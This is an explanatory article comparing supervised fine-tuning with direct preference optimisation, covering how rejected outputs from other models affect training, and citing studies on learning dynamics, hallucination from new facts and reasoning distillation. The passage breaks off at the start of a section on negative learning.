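# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation with rejected outputs from other models: what each teaches and where each falls short

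## What are the two kinds of training example, and what does each ask of the model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation both adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. SFT uses pairs consisting of an input, such as a user's question, and an output worth imitating. Preference optimisation uses triplets consisting of an input, a preferred output and a rejected output. Developers usually run SFT first, to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and then preference optimisation, to refine how it answers. The most widely used method for triplets is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

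A triplet adds a rejected output to a pair, which should help, but how much may depend on who wrote that output. In many public datasets another model wrote it, so it shows that model's errors, which the model being trained may not share. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. It could matter because of how each kind of example changes a model's probabilities.

### How a language model assigns probability to an output

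A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

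The same multiplication gives the probability of an output of any length. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $y_l$ for its $l$-th token and $y_{<l}$ for the tokens before that one. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The subscript $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Whole outputs have very small probabilities. A hundred-token answer has a probability of about two in ten billion even if each token has probability 0.8. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The log-probability of that answer is about −22.

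Training changes these probabilities in small moves called gradient steps. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. A gradient step raises the score of the target, the token that appears in the training text, and lowers all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write this change as the difference between the current distribution and the desired one. The target's score rises in proportion to one minus its current probability, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its current probability.

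Suppose the four words above were the whole vocabulary and the training text continued with "your". One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the probability of "your" from 0.15 to about 0.37. "All" drops from 0.44 to 0.30 and "the" from 0.33 to 0.25, while "that" barely changes. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the other words together lose what "your" gains, and here most of that loss falls on the words that were most probable.

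A real gradient step changes the scores only by changing the network's shared parameters, so training on one example also changes the predictions for others. Ren and Sutherland show this first with handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike. Similarly, raising the probability of one output in a language model slightly raises the probability of similar outputs.

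### The pair: imitate this output

OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, contains a suitably everyday input: a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred output is a short forecast, with morning clouds giving way to sunshine, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The rejected output is "It is not particularly cold in San Francisco today." As a pair, the example consists of the question and the forecast. As a triplet, it also includes the vaguer answer, with a label marking it as the worse of the two. (OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that the guide describes, but the format is the usual one. The guide accepts only one-turn examples, in which both outputs are the assistant's last message.)

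The SFT loss for a pair is the negative log-probability of the given output, summed over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the forecast, one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that the original training used the same next-token objective. The training text now consists of instructions with good responses instead.

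When the loss scores the word "sunshine" in the forecast, the context contains the forecast's own earlier words, even if the policy would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe it as ignoring the model's own prediction and always supplying the correct history. It makes training simple because the outputs already exist and the policy doesn't have to generate anything. But it also means that SFT on good outputs never trains the policy to continue from its own bad start, although in use it must build on the tokens it has already written.

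The SFT loss does not include the vague answer. That answer's probability can fall only because the forecast's probability rises and the total is fixed, or because both answers depend on the same parameters and the update happens to lower it. A triplet adds the vague answer to the loss.

### The triplet: from a ranking to a loss

A ranking gives less information than a curated answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the change as one in the unit of supervision, from a curated answer in SFT to a ranking of candidates in preference optimisation. A ranking is often the more realistic target, since a person may be able to tell which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. But it doesn't include the reason for the preference. The vague weather answer may be perfectly true, and the triplet records only that it lost.

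How does a ranking become something that gradient steps can act on? Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

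Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A gap of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, which we will use shortly in the derivation. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation to a messier process, in which annotators get tired and disagree, so using it doesn't require believing that human preferences really have this form.

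Before DPO, the usual procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a separate reward model on the comparisons, then adjusted the policy to produce outputs with high rewards. They did not let the policy go wherever the reward led. A penalty kept it near a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model itself. For each input, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

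The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could converge on a few odd outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the algebra line by line. The trick is to rewrite the objective as a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

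$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that increases with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. It is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output.

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

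$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the input alone. It adds the same amount to the reward of both outputs in a triplet, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it cancels. Now write $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and ask how probable it makes the recorded ranking. Let $d_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far the policy has moved an output's log-probability from the reference model's. The negative logarithm of the ranking's probability is then the DPO loss:

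$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Training averages this over all the triplets. There is no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training. The formula uses only log-probabilities of existing outputs, computed with teacher forcing as in SFT. For the rejected output, it therefore uses the probability the policy assigns to each token given that output's earlier tokens, including in passages the policy might never have started itself.

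### What the DPO loss rewards

The quantity in the brackets, before multiplication by $\beta$, is the margin. It is the log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one under the policy, less the same difference under the reference model. Because the margin is relative to the reference model, the loss can fall while the policy remains more likely to produce the rejected output. In the weather example, suppose the reference model gives the forecast a log-probability of −40 and the short, vague answer −30. The policy starts as a copy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, say the policy gives them −38 and −35. The gap in favour of the vague answer has shrunk from 10 to 3, so the margin is 7 and, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.40. The policy is still about twenty times as likely to produce the vague answer as the forecast.

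The loss also depends only on the difference, so log-probabilities of −45 and −42 would give the same margin and the same loss, even though the preferred output would then be less likely than when training began. In practice, training does sometimes make the preferred output less likely.

Each gradient step on the preference loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. The downward push is called the negative gradient, and SFT has no counterpart to it. Ren and Sutherland say informally that SFT teaches a model "what to do", while methods like DPO also teach it "what not to do".

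Both pushes have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The sigmoid factor starts at one half for every triplet, because every margin starts at zero. It approaches one if the policy ranks the triplet worse than the reference model did, and falls towards zero as the ranking improves. Training therefore concentrates on the triplets that remain badly ranked. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. However, the weight does not reflect how much better the preferred output really is. Lambert counts this among DPO's weaknesses, since a triplet does not record whether the rejected output was nearly as good or much worse.

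A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Beta multiplies the margin, so when beta is larger, a smaller margin is enough to give the recorded ranking the same probability. For a probability of 95%, the policy needs a margin of about 30 when beta is 0.1 but only about 3 when beta is 1, and beyond that margin the training updates shrink toward zero. OpenAI accordingly describes high values as conservative. Its guide allows anything from 0 to 2, while Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range.

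### Whose outputs fill the triplet?

The DPO loss uses the same formula whether the policy, another company's model or a person wrote the triplet. Authorship matters indirectly, because it affects the probabilities that the policy assigns to the two outputs when training begins.

An output is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if another model, a person or a much older copy of the policy wrote it. As Ren and Sutherland observe, off-policy outputs are likely to have low probability under the policy, whereas a model's own samples tend to have high probability. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also count samples from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, as on-policy. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts any output to which the reference model gives a non-trivial probability, regardless of who wrote it. This looser definition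 allows for the fact that another model's mistake may be one the policy would readily make too. Here, a bad output is called the policy's own mistake if the policy itself produces it with appreciable probability.

On-policy outputs become off-policy as training changes the model. The original DPO recipe samples both outputs from the reference model, which is identical to the policy only at the first step. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) even classes outputs that the model generated before training as off-policy from the start.

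One remedy is to keep sampling during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy writes several outputs for each input at every step, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs form a new triplet with the input. This requires a reward model, which DPO had removed. Sampling in rounds takes less compute. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) does this in its on-policy experiments. It samples two outputs per input from the current policy, uses a ranking model to choose between them, and resets the reference model at the start of each round.

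The two outputs in a triplet can come from different sources. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), industry commonly pairs a preferred output from an outside source with a rejected output from the policy. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, cite the example of SPIN, a method that assumes the outside source is better and so always takes the rejected output from the model about to be trained. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a model to carry out research tasks, instead takes both outputs from the SFT model. It pairs the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, producing about 21,000 triplets.

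The remaining combination, a preferred output from the policy and a rejected one from elsewhere, seems rarer as a deliberate design, but it can arise when outputs from the policy and other models are pooled. Lambert reports that the builders of Tülu 3, an open model, added outputs from the model they were training to a larger pool from other models, so the policy's output could be either the preferred or the rejected one in a triplet.

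| Preferred output | Rejected output | How such triplets arise |
|---|---|---|
| Another source | Another source | Public datasets of outputs from many models |
| Another source | The policy | A trusted answer against the policy's own attempt, as in SPIN |
| The policy | Another source | Mixed pools, when the policy's output wins the comparison |
| The policy | The policy | Best and worst of several samples, as in *OffSeeker* |

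### Why triplets from other models are common

Much of the open research on DPO uses triplets from the top row of the table. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five widely used open datasets for DPO, including UltraFeedback, which appears in many studies. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each instruction they drew four models at random and collected one output from each, 255,864 in all. GPT-4 then rated every output from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four outputs shown together so that it would score them consistently. The scores yield about 340,000 comparisons, while OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, a well-known dataset of human judgements, has fewer than 20,000.

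These datasets are appealing because they cost less to build and can be reused. Cui and colleagues built theirs because human comparisons were too slow and expensive for open-source developers to collect at scale. Huang and Goyal note that once such a dataset exists, anyone can train a new policy on it with no further sampling or labelling. On-policy triplets lack this advantage, since each new policy needs its own outputs and judgments, and those outputs start to go stale as soon as training begins. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would rather reuse public datasets than collect new comparisons. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they suggested first running SFT on the preferred outputs and using the result as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch with the model that produced the data. This SFT step brings the policy closer to the preferred outputs but doesn't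 train it directly on the rejected ones.

Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train a reward model and did not design it for DPO. A reward model has to score whatever text it receives, so it benefits from training on responses from a wide mix of models. Variety within each model family also makes the reward model less likely to give high scores to a family's style rather than to quality. DPO instead uses the same comparisons to adjust the probabilities of a single policy. A developer who trains a new model on UltraFeedback with DPO today is partly lowering the probability of responses that Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B generated in 2023, whether or not the new model was likely to produce them.

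## What does a model learn from single input-output pairs?

Training on the San Francisco forecast also changes the probabilities of the vague answer, paraphrases of either answer, and answers about the weather elsewhere. Many of SFT's strengths and weaknesses come from these side effects.

### How one update reaches other outputs

Ren and Sutherland split the side effect of a gradient step into three factors. Suppose the step trains on one context, $x_u$, and we want to know how it changes the prediction of the next token in another context, $x_o$. For a small step of size $\eta$,

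$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u).$$

This expression is easiest to read from right to left. $G$ is the error on the training example, the policy's current distribution minus the desired one, and the minus sign in front makes the update move the prediction towards the desired distribution. $K$ measures similarity between two contexts, and is large when the parameter changes that alter the prediction in one also alter it in the other. $A$ depends only on the current prediction for $x_o$, and converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities, keeping the probabilities summing to one. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares this to mechanics, with the error as the source of a force that the other two factors shape before it reaches its object.

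In the earlier four-word example, one step on "your" raised its probability from 0.15 to about 0.37. If a second context, such as "Goodbye and thanks for", has the same four starting probabilities and a similarity of one half to the first, its scores move half as far. The probability of "your" there rises to about 0.24, even though the second context never appeared in training. If the similarity were zero, the second context's probabilities would not change.

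This upward push fades as the error on the target shrinks. Once the model gives "your" a probability of 0.95 in the trained context, the remaining error is only 0.05, so training on it does little more to raise similar outputs. Different answers to the same question also compete for probability at the first token where they differ. A similar answer is therefore pushed up because it resembles the target and pushed down because it competes with it. Ren and Sutherland expect the upward push to be stronger early in training, while the error is large, and the downward push to be stronger later.

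The argument assumes that similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for handwritten digits. For language models, calculating $K$ requires too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on it.

### What happened to outputs that SFT never used

To test the prediction, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 triplets each from UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran SFT on only the inputs and preferred outputs, using four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models. For 500 of the training inputs, they also prepared a range of other outputs, and every 25 updates they measured the probability the policy assigned to each one.

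| Output tracked for a given question | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Its own preferred output (the training target) | Rises throughout |
| Its rejected output | Rises at first, then falls |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases of the preferred output | Rise at first, then fall |
| The preferred output for a question outside the training set | Rises at first, then falls |
| The preferred output for another training question | Keeps rising, more slowly than the target |
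| The words of the preferred output in random order | Falls throughout |

The rejected outputs eventually lost probability even though the model wasn't trained on them, but so did good paraphrases of the preferred output. Those paraphrases fell more slowly than the answer the policy gave before training, while paraphrases of the rejected output fell at about the same rate as that answer. This difference reversed when Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected outputs instead. SFT favours whatever resembles the target, so errors and harmless alternative wordings both lose probability only to the extent that they differ from it.

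The answers to other training questions behave differently because training directly raises the probability of each one in its own context, and some of that increase carries over to other questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to get cigarette smells out of a room, and an answer to a different training question, such as one about next month's video game releases, keeps gaining probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. This explanation is plausible, but they measured probabilities and did not count hallucinations. The log-probabilities of these misplaced answers also stayed below −100, so the model would almost never produce a whole one, and any hallucinations caused this way must come from fragments of them.

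Training on one ChatGPT output also strongly raised the probability of other ChatGPT outputs, even when their meanings were quite different. Ren and Sutherland suggest that each model has favourite idioms that distinguish its writing. If so, a policy trained on another model's outputs will easily pick up that model's style, whether or not it learns anything else.

### Facts the model does not know

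Demonstrations often contain facts that a model did not learn in its original training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County). They sorted the questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer across ten different prompts, either as its top answer or in 16 random samples per prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

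The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

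Learning where Benedict is can make a model worse at questions it could already answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, traced this effect to the resemblance between new names and real ones. They taught a small Qwen2.5 model which countries some invented places were in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely, but a million realistic names cut its accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the random codes never cut it by more than 4. Names that mixed real pieces with random ones had effects in between, and the loss grew steadily as the names became more like those of real cities. These differences suggest that guessing isn't the whole problem, as a popular explanation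 holds. On that explanation, SFT gets the model into the habit of guessing by rewarding it for answering whether or not it has any basis for an answer, so the kind of name shouldn't matter.

Much of the harm therefore comes from new facts interfering with old ones. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Kaplan and colleagues model the size of this push as the error on the new fact multiplied by the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two places, which is essentially Ren and Sutherland's product of error and similarity. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that newly learned facts leak into unrelated contexts, and that the probability of their key words before training predicts how much they leak. In an experiment with invented biographies, Dang, Hu and colleagues found that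 learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and that the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025).

Two methods have reduced this interference. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy from early in training, much like the penalty from which DPO is derived. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, it fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4. Dang and colleagues used a simpler method, recovering much of the lost accuracy by adding a small amount of known material late in training.

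But this doesn't rule out the guessing explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the model could originally answer, and a habit of guessing should show up mostly on questions that it can't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at those in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 demonstrations written by volunteers and removed every claim that the base model, Qwen3 4B, could not recall consistently when asked in several ways. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36% of the claims after training on the original demonstrations and 56% after training on the rewritten ones. However, the number of supported claims halved, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

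A controlled version of the experiment suggests where the caution came from. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals each, and varied the share of known claims in the other outputs. A model trained on unknown claims alone refused 4 of the biographies, one trained on an even mixture refused 13, and one trained on known claims alone refused 214. The sets also differed somewhat in how many claims each output contained, which may account for some of the difference. But such a large jump is hard to explain by interference, and we would expect it if demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know. Both explanations probably hold, but for different questions.

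Using the model's own outputs as demonstrations did not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues also tried this, with a method called FLAME, and evidence supported 34% of the claims. A model's own outputs might be expected to contain only what it knows, but they also contain its false beliefs, and SFT reinforces whatever it is given. More demonstrations did not help either. With the much larger SFT dataset built for Tülu 3, the supported share was again 34%. Later training stages may do more. When Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, the supported share in biographies rose from 31% at the SFT checkpoint to 46% at the DPO checkpoint, and refusals rose from 9 to 200. The two stages used different data, so the rejected outputs may not explain these changes.

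### Style without ability

By early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic questions, broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model, and more data sometimes lowered scores.

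The raters had been judging style. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Most crowd workers could not have told the difference without checking. The fingerprint result would lead us to expect this, because ChatGPT's style appears in every training example, while any particular fact appears in very few.

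The same paper also reports two encouraging results. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model to imitate ChatGPT only on factual questions of the kind Wikipedia answers, about 6,000 synthetic examples brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that task. They also found that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and concluded that developers should build better base models. Developers have since done so, and imitation now works much better.

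### How far good demonstrations go

The newer successes mostly involve reasoning. A strong teacher model writes out long step-by-step solutions, and a smaller student model learns from them by SFT, a process called distillation. The dataset can be tiny. *s1* (2025) picked 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 processors and would cost a few tens of dollars at ordinary cloud prices. The resulting model became more accurate the longer it reasoned, and blocking the token that ends its thinking and inserting the word "Wait" could make it reason for longer.

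With more data, distillation can greatly improve even a small model. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 4 billion parameters on 448,000 outputs from a teacher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The student scored 83.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 68.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. It beat several models with 32 billion parameters. Answers on these tests are either right or wrong, so copying only the teacher's style would not have raised the student's scores.

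Two differences may explain why this succeeded where the imitations of 2023 failed. First, the students start out much stronger, so the 1,000 examples probably drew out ability they already had rather than teaching them much mathematics. Second, the demonstrations are worked solutions, which show how to get to the answer, whereas a polished ChatGPT reply mostly shows the result. Nobody seems to have separated the two causes in a controlled experiment.

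Yan and colleagues also found that students improved most on passages to which the teacher gave high probability and the student gave low probability. This seems to contradict the lesson about unknown facts, but both could hold if the effect depends on whether the unfamiliar material is useful elsewhere. A new step in a proof may help with thousands of other problems, while knowing where Benedict is located helps with one question.

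More demonstrations improve performance, but how soon the gains level off depends on the task. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the data from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases added less than half a point each. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports no plateau in chemistry. As the data grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples, the score on the trained tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5, while performance on unrelated tasks declined slightly.

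Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The students were more accurate, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. But the length of R1's reasoning has a correlation of 0.64 with the time people take on the same problems, and the correlation for the students was only 0.34, below the 0.53 of the ordinary models. The students also used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, apparently with little regard to difficulty. The training did not aim to match human reaction times, so these results are weak evidence about whether the students can reason. They do suggest that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning better than they copied how R1 adjusts that length to the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a more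 extreme form of this, in which small distilled models repeat themselves and reconsider endlessly without giving a final answer.

Yan and colleagues trace some of these failures to SFT itself. One cause is teacher forcing, which lets errors build up over a long output. Another is the loss, which depends only on which tokens appear in the demonstration. A teacher's output is a random sample, so it sometimes includes a token to which the teacher gave a low probability. If the student already gives that token too much probability, training should lower it, but SFT can only raise it.

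## What does a rejected output add?

With a rejected output, the training signal depends on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one. As the weather example showed, the DPO loss can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely, sometimes much less likely.

### A signal about ratios

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50. After some training, the policy gives them −45 and −75. The gap has widened from 10 to 30, so the margin is 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled margin has risen from 0 to 2 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. The policy now gives the recorded ranking a probability of 88%, up from 50%. Yet the preferred output's log-probability has fallen by 5, which makes that output about 150 times less likely ($e^5 \approx 148$). The SFT loss on it would have risen from 40 to 45.

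The probability that both outputs lost has gone to other outputs, and the DPO loss does not determine which ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Starting from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the dataset's outputs for a given input by the same factor and divide the remaining probability in any way among outputs outside the dataset, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. The loss therefore fixes the ratios between outputs in the data but not their total probability, so a policy could rank the outputs in every triplet correctly while almost never producing any of them.

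Whether training makes an output more or less likely also depends on the outputs it is compared with. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, with four outputs per instruction, the same output can be preferred in one triplet and rejected in another. Kim and colleagues show that, if we ignore similarities between outputs, a gradient step makes an output more likely only when that output wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's current margins imply. All margins start at zero, which implies a 50% chance of winning. An output that wins 80% of its comparisons therefore becomes more likely at first, but it would become less likely if the margins came to imply a 90% chance.

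Lowering the rejected output's probability is often the easiest way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that gives the preferred output a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Lowering the rejected output's probability by 0.05 halves it and adds 0.69 to the margin, while raising the preferred output's probability by 0.05 adds only 0.12. The paper points out that the loss can approach its minimum as the rejected output's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the preferred output's probability.

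Some developers restore an absolute signal by adding the SFT loss on the preferred output to the DPO loss. This works, but it is sensitive to how the two losses are weighted. In Cho and colleagues' analysis, the gradient term that raises the preferred output's probability has weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$, where $m$ is the margin and $\alpha$ is the weight of the SFT loss. At the common settings of 0.1 for $\beta$ and 1 for $\alpha$, the SFT part of this weight is at least ten times as large as the DPO part, and its share grows as the margin grows. The preferred output's probability is then raised mostly by imitation, and the policy can drift far from the reference model.

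### What a contrast can carry

SFT on the San Francisco forecast raises the probability of every word in it, including the morning clouds and the choice of Fahrenheit. The pair doesn't show which of these details made it a good answer. Suppose a triplet's rejected output is the same forecast with a high of 86°F instead of 68°F. The policy gives the words before that number the same log-probabilities in both outputs, so they cancel in the margin, and the whole update comes from the number and the words after it.

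The chosen and rejected outputs in a real triplet rarely differ in only one feature. The forecast and the vague answer differ in length, tone and detail, and the label applies to all of these differences at once. We therefore expect a model to learn more from a rejected output that is nearly right.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on school science questions, such as which of four substances is a compound (table salt, not salt water). They trained one version of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones. To choose an answer, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first version minus its log-likelihood under the second. This let them vary the number of wrong answers separately, though the method differs from DPO, which trains a single policy.

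The base model got 60% of the test questions right. SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding a version of the model trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of that second gain came from going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Plausible wrong answers worked best, although even random text from an unrelated test brought accuracy to about 70%. SFT had made the correct answers more likely without making the plausible wrong ones much less likely, which fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that SFT initially makes rejected outputs more likely along with preferred ones.

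Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already knew many of the answers and that wrong examples helped it to separate them from plausible alternatives. That is probably part of the explanation, but the second version may also have learned how examiners write wrong options, because those in training and testing came from the same set of exams. The combined system can also only choose among given answers, which is a different task from writing a good one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning and describes training a separate model to produce plausible but wrong solutions as negative examples.

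A contrast can also take a policy beyond the preferred output. SFT trains the policy to imitate that output, so the policy has nothing more to learn from it once it gives it a probability of 1. A triplet shows how the preferred output differs from the rejected one, for example by being more specific, and the policy can take that difference further than the preferred output does.

There is some evidence that training with rejected outputs improves a model more than SFT on preferred outputs alone. When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 judged the DPO model's answers better than the preferred answers in the test set. SFT on the preferred answers did not achieve this. In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, further SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved a model already trained with SFT, while DPO on the full triplets produced summaries that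 beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time. The rejected outputs in both experiments came from a model other than the policy, an unknown large model in the first and a similarly trained model in the second.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of that name, compares SFT and DPO more directly, using the same preferred outputs from Qwen3-32B for both. SFT on these outputs lowered the model's scores on every evaluation, probably because they were weaker than the data it had already trained on. DPO, with outputs from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones, produced strong gains in mathematics and coding. The model could still learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected outputs, even though imitating the preferred ones made it worse.

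### When rejected outputs do the steering

These experiments compare models after training, so they can't separate the effect of the upward push from that of the downward push. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a method called endpoint probing.

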